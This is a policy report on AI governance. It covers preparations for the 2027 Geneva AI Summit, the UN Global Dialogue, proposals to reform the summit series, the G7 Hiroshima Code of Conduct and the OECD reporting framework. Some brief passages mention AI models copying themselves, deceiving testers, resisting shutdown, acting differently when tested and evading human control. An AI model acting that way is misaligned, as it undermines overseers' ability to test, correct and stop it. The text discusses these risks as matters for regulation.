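No formal procedure exists for choosing a host, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers by Switzerland's communications ministry (UVEK) and foreign ministry (EDA). Instead, the previous, current and next hosts consult informally. Albert Rösti, the communications minister, had expressed Switzerland's interest in hosting at Bletchley Park and in Paris. In late 2025 his officials were raising money for the event and still waiting for India's official agreement.

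According to the papers, the ministries wanted to present Switzerland as a strong place for AI, encourage its smaller firms to use the technology, and protect Geneva's position as a centre of diplomacy. They wrote that UN headquarters was trying to move parts of digital policy, including AI governance, from Geneva to New York, and that Gulf and European cities were competing for international organisations.

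### Priorities, leadership and budget

In August 2026 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the event page of the communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: AI as "a driver for prosperity and progress for all" and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority restores the word "safe", which was absent from the New Delhi declaration, but names no specific danger. BAKOM says the framework should leave room for new developments.

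Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will coordinate the summit as the government's delegate. Rösti's ministry leads the preparations. The main event should cost around CHF 6 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The ministries estimate that Britain spent about CHF 43 million on its summit and France about CHF 11 million.

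The summit will cost little partly because Switzerland wants ministers to come instead of heads of state and government, whose security and protocol would add several million francs. UVEK and EDA conceded that the summits at Bletchley Park and in Paris, which leaders attended, had drawn far more attention than the one in Seoul. But they expected Switzerland to lose less by inviting ministers than a large country with a powerful president would. The summit will also save money because Geneva will already be hosting AI for Good at the time, an annual event of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

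By the end of 2025, cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society groups had promised the ministries CHF 2.5 million to cover part of the summit's cost. The government says these contributions will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. Switzerland could make this easier to believe by publishing the sponsors' names and the amounts.

Rösti wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later in the Emirates, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) describes his aim as "stable and effective processes", and the declaration is the most concrete form Switzerland has given to that aim. Most earlier hosts started a new text, so a declaration revised by two successive hosts would be a real but modest change.

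### The Swiss argument over extreme risks

Rösti favours as little regulation as possible and wants companies to set their own standards for trustworthy AI. He told Blick that he did not want to "choke off" innovation. In September he said the summit's main purpose was to make Switzerland attractive to AI companies and that progress in international cooperation came second, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*.

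Members of parliament from every group objected and wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks, Schurter (2026) reported in October in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. They had some international support, as 22 heads of state and government had called in September for stricter international oversight of the most capable systems (Reich, 2026, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

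Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues in parliament asked the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks. The government opposed this, though it shared part of the concern (Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026)). Cross-party motions made the weaker request that Switzerland work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. They also asked it to support an international network for shared safety standards and independent testing. In November the government said, without giving reasons, that it was ready to accept these motions and left the decision to the National Council, the lower house, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*.

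These positions are compatible, because a government can want light rules for most AI and still want a minimum standard for a few very dangerous systems. But minimum standards would require governments to agree on how much danger is too much. The ministers who met in Seoul committed to doing this and did not. Switzerland has only until June to prepare for such an agreement.

Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who backed the cross-party motions, wants Geneva to become the place where the world negotiates rules for the greatest AI risks, as Basel has been for banks. *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026) also proposes that Switzerland's cybersecurity testing institute become an independent tester of AI, because developers still largely test their own models.

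### The UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The United Nations describes it as a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society share good practices. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session. Staff from the ITU, UNESCO, the UN's digital office and the secretary-general's office form a joint secretariat.

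The first session of the UN dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. On the opening day, Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* reported more than 170 countries. The UN later counted 163 delegations and over 3,000 participants. Six heads of state and government attended, including the presidents of Bulgaria, Estonia and Rwanda, according to the United Nations' *Featured Attendees (2026)*.

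Participants in the Dialogue do not negotiate. Each session ends with a summary by the co-chairs, a format meant to let every country take part on an equal footing. In 2026 delegates met in four groups to discuss AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The co-chairs then listed four areas of emerging agreement. Three matched the groups on opportunities, divides and rights, and the fourth was the need for cooperation and the UN's role in it. The list had no separate point on safe AI, perhaps because the delegations disagreed on the subject or because the co-chairs found nothing new to report.

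At the session, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced a pledge on child safety and a network to help countries build AI capacity, and again asked for a global fund. An online hub collected more than 350 voluntary commitments and projects from participants.

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses AI's opportunities, risks and impacts for the Dialogue. The secretary-general proposes 40 experts after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years in a personal capacity. The panel's scope is broader than that of the International AI Safety Report. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened, which left delegations little time to prepare a response.

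The next Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. Its co-chairs come from Saint Kitts and Nevis and from South Korea.

### What the summits lack

The Dialogue has a mandate, a fixed list of seven themes and staff who remain between sessions, while the AI summits have none of these and each host sets a new agenda. Ministers in Seoul set a deadline for proposals on risk thresholds, but when it arrived, the hosts in Paris had chosen other subjects and nobody was responsible for following up. Developers promised in New Delhi to publish findings on how people use their systems by the next summit, and the same could happen to that promise in Geneva.

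Velasco and colleagues add that the early hosts knew a lot about advanced AI safety, which later hosts may not. The intervals between summits have also grown, from about six months before Seoul to nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva. Their memo compares several ways of organising the series:

| Element | Practice so far | What the memo recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of host | Informal agreement among hosts | Bids and a vote, two years ahead, rotating between regions where feasible |
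| Secretariat | Each host's own staff | Small core team that stays on, plus the host's staff |
| Participants | Host decides | Core group for advanced AI, wider group for public benefits |
| Agenda | Host decides | Plan over several years, with three successive hosts coordinating |
| Frequency | Six to sixteen months apart | Every year, with meetings of ministers and experts in between |

The loose arrangement also has advantages. Britain held the first summit within five months of announcing it, and India could make access the main subject because no committee could block the choice. Velasco and colleagues themselves list the ability to meet regularly without a formal structure as one of the series' strengths.

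### Proposals for reform

**A separate track for safety.** Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks, the first of which would deal with governing advanced AI. They argue that a clear scope helps negotiators, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They warn that a broad summit could turn into a debate about general technology policy, such as the regulation of social media.

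The main difficulty is deciding who belongs to the first track. Its members would choose the hosts, and only members could bid to host. Switzerland might not qualify under criteria such as national AI capabilities or jurisdiction over leading developers, although the memo also suggests counting a country's regulatory framework. Poorer countries would mostly discuss benefits in the second track, while others decided how to handle dangers that affect poorer countries too. The memo would also admit the leading AI companies to the first track, with observer status as a fallback. Two of its many co-authors worked at Google DeepMind. Companies know their systems best, but membership would give them a say over the agenda for governing their own products, as the critics of 2023 feared.

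The track would also need the United States. Velasco and colleagues wrote before Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, after which American support for a safety forum looked less likely.

Hosts could alternate themes, with safety the main subject at one summit and access at the next. Each summit would be easier to prepare, and neither subject could disappear for good. But severe risks would get full attention only at every second summit, which at recent intervals means more than two years apart. Velasco and colleagues want interim meetings because AI changes so quickly, and alternating themes would make those meetings even more necessary.

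The memo describes three options for a secretariat, which differ in how permanent they are. The least permanent is a small working group under each host, and the most formal is an independent office inside an international organisation. Velasco and colleagues prefer the middle option, a semi-permanent team that could grow, because it would preserve some institutional memory without a large bureaucracy. A formal office could follow up old promises more firmly, but it would need a budget and governments would have to agree on its powers. A host that paid for its own summit might also resent an office telling it what to discuss.

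Andrey's comparison with Basel supports at least the middle course. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has a permanent secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements, and its members are authorities that can enforce the standards at home. A summit held every year or so could set up a secretariat fairly cheaply, but enforcement depends on national laws, which most countries still lack for frontier AI.

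After the Paris summit, some European officials considered moving towards a merger with the UN dialogue. A merger would give the summit series universal membership and an existing secretariat, and spare small governments and charities the cost of attending two sets of meetings. Participants at a May 2026 workshop described this overlap as "summit proliferation", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). The initiative, a digital rights alliance, held the workshop with India's Centre for Communication Governance and the Swiss communications office.

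However, the Dialogue's rules exclude negotiation, so governments could not move the work on common standards there without changing its mandate. The United States has also rejected global governance of AI, though it endorsed a summit declaration in New Delhi. Velasco and colleagues suggest regular contact instead of a merger, with coordinated schedules and shared information. Swiss officials told the workshop that they also wanted to give the summit series a firmer form without duplicating the UN. Switzerland has its own interest in keeping the two separate, because a merger could speed the move of AI diplomacy to New York.

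Workshop participants also proposed a public list of summit promises, each with a named owner and a deadline, together with reviews between summits and independent monitoring. One model was the traffic-light system for tracking countries' progress after the UN reviews their human rights records. Participants accepted that organisers might at first manage only a simple tracker. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), based on a separate consultation, found clear frustration with summits that produce principles without implementation, and a demand for practical tools such as audit templates.

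A register of commitments would require less agreement than the other reforms, because governments would not have to settle who belongs to a core group or which subject matters most. Switzerland could start one with the New Delhi promises that fall due in June. The register could not force anyone to keep a promise, and many summit texts are too vague to tell whether their promises have been kept. For that reason, the workshop's Asian group suggested giving every new commitment an owner and a review process from the start.

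## The Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers

The G7's Code of Conduct, unchanged since October 2023, lists eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, whereas each host of an AI summit has produced a new declaration. The actions range from testing for weapons risks to working on climate and education, and developers mostly decide for themselves how much to do on each.

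### From a discussion to a code

In May 2023 the G7 leaders asked their ministers to discuss generative AI, but not to write a code. By September the digital ministers had decided to write one, which they called "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". The G7's statement that month contained ten draft principles for developers, which became the first ten headings of the final texts with modest changes. The ministers had drafted the first as a duty to take safety measures before release, but the final version covers a system's entire development and use. They also dropped the word "environmental" from the heading on research into risks.

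None of the ten draft headings covered training data or copyright, although the G7 leaders had named intellectual property as a topic in May. The ministers wrote that they would keep considering the subject, and the October version added an eleventh heading on data, privacy and intellectual property.

On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed two finished documents, a set of guiding principles for developers and the Code itself. They called on developers to commit to the Code and told their ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The G7 ministers endorsed this Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December. It has four parts:

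- the OECD's report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI;
- the guiding principles;
- the Code of Conduct;
- joint projects, such as a competition for ideas to counter disinformation.

The leaders acknowledged the framework on 6 December, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The ministers also planned a website listing the organisations that commit to the Code. However, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that companies have not signed on to the Code as they have to some national commitments.

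### How the principles and the Code fit together

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven principles with a few sentences on each. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* uses the same principles as headings and adds detail, such as the risks developers should test for.

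The third document, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, dates from December and extends the same eleven principles, where relevant, to everyone who provides, deploys or uses advanced AI. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot cannot test it during training but can monitor how staff use it. Under a twelfth principle, all these actors should improve their own and others' understanding of AI and share information about new risks.

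The Code is longer than the developers' principles but weaker in places. In the principles, the G7 wants developers to support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", but in the Code, transparency is only one of several measures that developers "could" take. The principles rule out systems that "enable criminal misuse", while the Code rules out those that "promote" it. The Code's wording excludes less, because a developer can enable a crime without promoting it. The G7 published both texts on the same day and did not explain the differences.

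None of the three documents gives a test for deciding which systems count as advanced.

### The eleven actions

*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) sorts the code's actions into three groups by purpose.

| Purpose | No. | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | 1 | Test for risks and reduce them at every stage, especially before release |
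| | 2 | Look for flaws, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them |
| | 5 | Adopt and publish policies on risk management and privacy, and train staff in them |
| | 6 | Protect models, servers and data from hackers and insiders |
| | 7 | Use watermarks or similar methods so that people can recognise AI-generated content |
| | 11 | Check the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property |
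| Dealing with others | 3 | Publish what a system can do, where it fails and what it is suitable for |
| | 4 | Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society |
| Serving society | 8 | Give priority to research on reducing social, safety and security risks |
| | 9 | Give priority to building AI that helps with the climate, health and education |
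| | 10 | Help to develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate |

Technical standards fit awkwardly in the last group, since developers would use many of them for testing and security.

### Action 1 and its seven risks

Action 1 is the longest and the closest to the first AI summit's concerns. Under it, developers should combine their own tests with independent ones, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should run these tests in secure environments at several points in a system's life, and keep records of the datasets, processes and decisions behind it to make problems traceable to their source.

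The G7 then names seven kinds of risk:

- **Weapons.** A system might make it easier to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** A system might help people find and exploit weaknesses in software.
- **Health and safety.** A system might control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure.
- **Self-replication.** A model might copy itself or train other models.
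- **Bias and unlawful effects.** A system might discriminate against people or lead to breaches of privacy law.
- **Threats to democracy and human rights.** A system might spread disinformation or harm privacy.
- **Chain reactions.** One event might set off others that harm a whole city, field of activity or community.

The list combines frontier risks with broader social ones and does not rank them, so a developer that tests thoroughly for bioweapons but ignores discrimination, or the reverse, has done only part of the work. The list covers loss of human control only in part, including self-replication but not models that deceive their testers or resist being shut down. It also omits job losses.

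Organisations "commit to devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate" and to work with others on reducing them, "in particular systemic risks", which the G7 does not define. Their testing and safeguards should seek to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The G7 does not specify what test result would make a risk unreasonable, or require a developer to hold back a system that produces such a result. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments seven months later promised to set their own limits.

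### Actions 8 and 9 on social harms and social benefits

Under action 8, developers should give priority to research that reduces social, safety and security risks. The G7's examples of this research are almost all about society:

- democratic values and human rights;
- the protection of children and vulnerable groups;
- intellectual property and privacy;
- bias, disinformation and the manipulation of information.

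Organisations also commit to investing in tools that reduce harm and to managing the risks of advanced AI, including its effects on the environment and climate. The ministers had removed this concern from the heading, but it reappears in the body of the text.

Unlike most of the other actions, Action 9 concerns what developers build. They should prioritise AI systems that address "the world's greatest challenges", such as the climate crisis, global health and education, in support of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They should also back programmes that teach students, workers and the wider public what AI can and cannot do. The G7 wants developers to work with civil society and community groups to choose which problems to address, which would give outsiders some influence over a company's research.

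Both actions are hard to check. The G7 asks developers to "prioritize" these things but doesn't say over what, or what share of spending or staff they should get. A company with one project on medical diagnosis could claim to follow action 9 even if nearly all its engineers worked on advertising. Action 1 is also vague, but it is easier to check than a company's general priorities because an outsider can at least ask which tests the company ran on a given model and what they showed.

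Similar documents from G7 members do not all include these two actions. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found no counterpart to either in Canada's voluntary code, and none to action 9 in the British government's guidance on frontier AI safety. The White House commitments of 2023 did include a promise to use AI to help address society's greatest challenges.

*The Gender Code* (2025), a study of gender in international AI governance, points out that neither the developers' principles nor the Code mentions gender. The study accepts that developers could apply the general duties on risk and data quality to harms that particularly affect women. The Code also does not call for diverse development teams, which could help developers notice such harms.

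### How a model release would work under the Code

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model that writes software and answers questions about health.

Under the code, the company tests the model for the seven risks before release, using its own staff and independent outsiders. It checks its training data for bias and adds safeguards for personal data and copyrighted work. It limits access to the model's weights and watches for theft by insiders. It also publishes its risk management policy.

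If tests show that a model is very good at finding weaknesses in software, the company does not have to remove this ability, because the G7 accepts that offensive cyber capabilities can also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The company should reduce the danger, perhaps by limiting who can use the ability, but it decides for itself how much reduction is enough.

At release, the G7 expects the company to publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases". The report describes the safety evaluations, the red-teaming results, the model's important limitations and its possible effects on fairness and privacy. A clinic, for example, should be able to tell from the report whether the model is suitable for advising patients. Where technically feasible, the company also marks output with an identifier of the model that produced it, which need not reveal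 anything about the user.

The G7 does not set a deadline for the report, so a company that published it a month after release, as Google did with its safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro, could still claim to have followed the Code.

After release, the company should monitor how people use the model. The G7 suggests paying outsiders who report weaknesses. If someone finds a way to make the model give dangerous medical advice, the company should record the incident, reduce the risk, update its published information and share what it learned with other developers and, where appropriate, public authorities. The G7 does not require the company to withdraw the model or compensate a patient who followed the advice.

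### Discretion and unacceptable uses

Some form of "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears more than a dozen times in the Code. Developers should take all eleven actions in a manner "commensurate to the risks", which they assess themselves. They can therefore match their effort to the system, but a company that underestimates a danger can also do less about it and still follow the Code as written.

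Some of this flexibility is reasonable. The Code is open to universities, charities and public bodies as well as large companies, and a laboratory that builds a music generator has little reason to test it for nuclear risks. The G7 governments also wanted to be free to implement the actions in different ways. But the G7 could have let developers choose which tests to run and still asked them to give reasons whenever they judged an action inappropriate.

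The Code's verbs also vary in strength. Organisations "commit" to attend to the seven risks and to carry out the research in action 8. Under action 11, they "are encouraged" to control the quality of their data and to respect privacy and copyright. The Code therefore addresses the creators' complaints of 2023 in some of its softest wording. The G7 uses "must" only for states' own obligations under human rights law. It uses "should" even when it tells developers to comply with applicable laws, which already bind them.

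The firmest passage comes before the eleven actions. The G7 rules out building or using advanced AI in any way that:

- weakens democratic values;
- does particular harm to a person or a community;
- helps terrorists;
- promotes its use for crime;
- creates "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights.

The G7 calls such uses "not acceptable", without the qualifier "as appropriate". But it does not name any product or practice that falls under the ban, and "substantial" is as open to interpretation as "unreasonable". The EU's AI Act is more specific, prohibiting social scoring and certain kinds of predictive policing, among other things. A company can more easily check whether its product gives people social scores than whether it undermines democratic values.

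### The Code and national rules

One aim of the Hiroshima Process is interoperability, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes. Here, this means that different countries' rules are compatible enough that a company following one set has done much of the work of complying with another. Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that the G7 is well placed to achieve this because most companies that develop advanced AI are based in its member countries.

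They compared each of the eleven actions with the closest provisions in five jurisdictions as of August 2024, using the AI Act for the EU and voluntary codes, guidelines or company commitments for Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most actions had a counterpart in all five, and they concluded that the Code was already highly compatible with members' approaches. Apart from Canada's and Britain's omissions on social benefit, the main gap was that the American commitments had no counterpart to action 11, on data and intellectual property.

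This comparison shows that governments worry about the same subjects, but it is weaker evidence that they demand the same things. Both the Code and the AI Act cover testing, but a developer that skips a test breaks the law under the Act and only a voluntary commitment under the Code. Some of the agreement arose because Japan led the G7 talks and then wrote the Hiroshima principles into its own AI Guidelines for Business. These guidelines, produced by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and other ministries, have a section based on the principles for all AI actors.

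Habuka and Socol de la Osa see two ways for a voluntary code to gain force. First, companies can refer to it in contracts, and courts can consider it when deciding whether a company is liable for harm, though they give no example of a court using this one. Second, governments can copy or cite it in their own rules. They suggested that the EU do this in the codes of practice under the AI Act, and that Canada do it in the AI bill then before its parliament. Japan's guidelines are the clearest example so far of a government doing this. Canada's industry ministry, ISED, has used the principles more modestly, applying them to smaller firms in its *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*.

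### Gaps on human rights and proposed remedies

Habuka and Socol de la Osa support the Code but think it is too vague to guide companies. They want the G7 to define "advanced AI systems", perhaps by the computing power or data used in training, and to add a glossary. They would also classify systems by potential harm and name further risks, including invented answers and AI's effects on jobs. They recommend standard formats for transparency and incident reports so that readers can compare companies, as well as certification of high-risk systems and repeated audits.

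They criticize the Code for endorsing human rights without explaining what protecting them involves. They want safeguards for freedom of expression, human oversight of high-risk uses and explanations for people affected by an AI system's decision. They also want rules for governments, because the Code deals with developers, while a state that uses AI in policing or the courts can seriously harm rights. These rules would require a legal basis, a legitimate aim, independent oversight and a way to challenge the result.

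The Code's most important gap is that it contains no procedure for complaints or compensation, so it does not help someone whom an AI system has wrongly refused a loan. Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose that developers and deployers offer ways to settle disputes, and that G7 members discuss shifting the burden of proof. A company might then have to show that its system did not cause the damage, which would help victims who cannot examine how the system works.

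The G7 could adopt the glossary and the reporting formats by editing the Code, but only a legislature or a court can change the burden of proof. A voluntary code therefore cannot provide the remedies that would help injured people most. Those remedies require national laws, which the G7 left to each member.

CAIDP reached a similar conclusion in June 2025. It welcomed the Hiroshima Process but told the G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It asked them to turn the principles into enforceable law and to require companies to terminate systems that evade human control. The termination requirement would also fill the gap that action 1 leaves on loss of control.

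### A living document without revisions

The G7 calls the Code a "living document" and promises in it to review and update the text "as necessary", but it appears not to have revised it by late 2026. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications still publishes the October 2023 wording on its website. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) offers no later version, and CAIDP's timeline of the process, which runs to March 2026, lists no revision.

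Companies now report on the Code using the second version of a questionnaire. In October 2026, Japan's communications minister told his G7 colleagues that the Hiroshima Process should respond quickly to new risks, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

A stable text lets companies compare their reports from year to year and keeps national guidelines that refer to it from going out of date. But the G7 wrote the Code before most companies had safety frameworks and before AI agents were used outside test environments. It does not cover how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

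On 9 November 2026, France, Canada and four countries outside the G7 joined Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and others in promising a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Hiroshima Process with helping to lay the groundwork. The signatories name loss of control as a risk to reduce. They also plan to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which is close to what Habuka and Socol de la Osa wanted the G7 to add to the Code.

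## The Hiroshima reporting framework and the countries and companies that joined

The G7 published its Code of Conduct in 2023 with no way to find out whether developers followed it, so it later added the Reporting Framework. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The OECD does not check whether the answers in these reports are true. Japan has gathered 69 countries and the European Union into the Friends Group, though few of these governments have taken on a specific task.

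### From pilot to launch

G7 ministers meeting in Trento in March 2024 promised to develop ways of monitoring the Code, and the G7 then asked the OECD to do this. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with experts from companies, universities and civil society, and tested it between 9 July and 6 September. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries took part, including developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. The next steps were to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes, design an online form and propose a brand for participants.

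The OECD launched the final version of the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, and asked for the first reports by 15 April. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* names ten companies that had already pledged to take part in the first round. All ten reported, nine in April and Amazon at the end of October.

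### The 39 questions

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, each covering particular actions in the Code. The examples below are shortened questions from the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

| Section | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How do you define types of risk, such as unreasonable risks? |
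| Risk management and information security | 8 | How do you limit access to unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | Do you publish your systems' capabilities and limitations? |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | Do you report incidents publicly? |
| Recognising AI-generated content | 2 | Do you use labels or watermarks? |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 | What research are you pursuing to reduce environmental risks? |
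| Human and global interests | 4 | Do you work with community groups on global challenges? |

Like the Code, the first question leaves each organisation to define "unreasonable risks". None of the 39 questions mentions weapons or self-replicating models, two of the seven risks in the Code, so a developer could answer every question without discussing either.

Many of the framework's questions ask only whether an organisation does something. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found that this wording produced answers with little detail. For example, companies wrote that they had privacy policies but said little about how they kept personal details out of a model's answers.

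### Who may report and what the OECD checks

An organisation that develops or uses advanced AI can report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries outside these groups, though three of them are EU members whose status was unclear. One of the 13 was the United Arab Emirates, home to G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which both signed the Seoul commitments but could not have reported under the framework.

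The organisation confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff then check three things:

- the organisation is based in an eligible country;
- it has answered every question;
- its links work.

"Not applicable" seems to count as an answer, since several published reports contain it. The OECD does not assess the substance of any answer, and it publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it.

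Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire appear under a "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's website. The listing is not an endorsement, and the OECD may remove an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting, ignores requests for further information, gives inaccurate answers or acts against what it reported. The last two grounds could give the scheme some force, but the OECD does not examine the answers, so it would probably learn of a false one only from a journalist, an employee or a rival.

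### What an answer looks like

Anthropic published its first report on 15 April 2025. In answer to the first question, on how it defines and classifies risks, it directed readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website. In 33 of the 39 answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company does little more than point to another page.

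Anthropic's few direct answers are more useful. It says all staff read its security and privacy policies when they join and every year afterwards, and learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy during onboarding. It also lists how it tells people they are dealing with a machine, such as reminders at sign-up and notices in conversations that its Claude models can make mistakes. Asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, it answers only "yes".

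A company that links to its own pages has to update only one description of its practices. But it can change those pages after reporting, so a reader in late 2026 cannot be sure what Anthropic's practices were when it reported. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the first 24 reports relied heavily on links, and they want companies to answer within the form even if they have to copy the text.

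The reports vary widely in length and content. Microsoft's first report was 60 pages long, OpenAI's was 30 and Anthropic's was 10, according to a table by Bogen and colleagues. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten staff, described how it advises its clients.

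### Reconciling the numbers

Published counts of the framework's reports differ mainly because they were made at different times. The OECD published 19 reports in April 2025, and one from TELUS Digital in May brought the total to 20. By late November there were 24, and a December report from the Indian company Infosys brought the total for the framework's first version to 25. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says that its 2025 study analysed all 25, but the study came out in September and covers 20.

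On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0 of the framework. Sixteen of the 31 organisations had also reported under the first version, and the other 15 were new. Four more organisations reported in November. Nine of the original 25, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, have not reported again, and by the end of November their reports were all more than a year old.

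The French technology site Clubic (2026) reported in May that 56 French companies and organisations had joined, but this is almost certainly the number of organisations worldwide that had promised to use version 2.0. An OECD (2026) list has 55 legible names, including at least 18 non-French organisations such as Fujitsu, Infosys, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Japanese government put the worldwide total at 57. Only nine of the 31 organisations that reported in October were French, and a tenth French organisation reported in November.

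Not every organisation that pledged has reported. Of the 55 organisations on the OECD's list, about 20 had reported by the end of November, two months after the first reports under the new version appeared. Softbank, Capgemini and Mistral were among those that had not. The ten companies that pledged in 2025 had a higher reporting rate, though they were mostly large firms with staff to write the reports.

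### Which developers report

| Developer | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| Amazon | October 2025 | Pledged, no report |
| Cohere | None | October 2026 |
| Mistral | None | Pledged, no report |
| Meta, xAI, Nvidia | None | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | None | None |

The table is based on the OECD's list of reports at the end of November 2026, which includes no Chinese organisations. Samsung and Naver, the two South Korean companies that signed the Seoul commitments, have not submitted reports. The South Korean participants are By My Side Labs and Fayston Preparatory School, a private school.

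No organisation listed under Britain or Italy has submitted a report, although Italy held the G7 presidency when the OECD developed the questionnaire and British organisations took part in the pilot. Google's reports may cover some work by Google DeepMind, its London-based laboratory.

### What the first reports contained

Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. The main findings, which the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises, concern how organisations describe their work:

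- **Risk.** Many organisations combine measurements with expert judgement and let testers attack their systems. Developers of highly capable models set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms pay more attention to risks to society as a whole and have more advanced tests.
- **Security.** Organisations commonly release systems in stages, filter data and monitor systems as they run. A few are exploring security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring.
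- **Openness.** Companies that serve consumers publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly put the information in contracts. Many organisations cooperate with governments and universities, but fewer with civil society.
- **AI-generated content.** Most organisations tell users when AI is involved. Larger firms are trying out watermarks and similar tools, but few organisations use them widely.
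- **Social benefit.** Organisations describe projects on health, education, accessibility and the climate, and often connect them to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that organisations often named EU legislation as an influence on their policies. Voluntary reports may therefore partly describe what companies already do to comply with the law.

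These findings are a fair guide to what organisations consider good practice, but weaker evidence of what they do. Bogen and colleagues read the 20 reports and four later ones, and found that most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in place from plans and trials. Many described tests without giving error rates or scores. The developers of the largest models sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on documents they had already published, although they face the most public scrutiny and have the most staff to respond.

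The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information on particular systems, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote as developers, six as users of other companies' systems, and the rest took mixed or other approaches. A hospital choosing between two suppliers could learn something from each report, but might find that one covered only company-wide practices while the other included details of particular systems.

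### Version 2.0 and smaller firms

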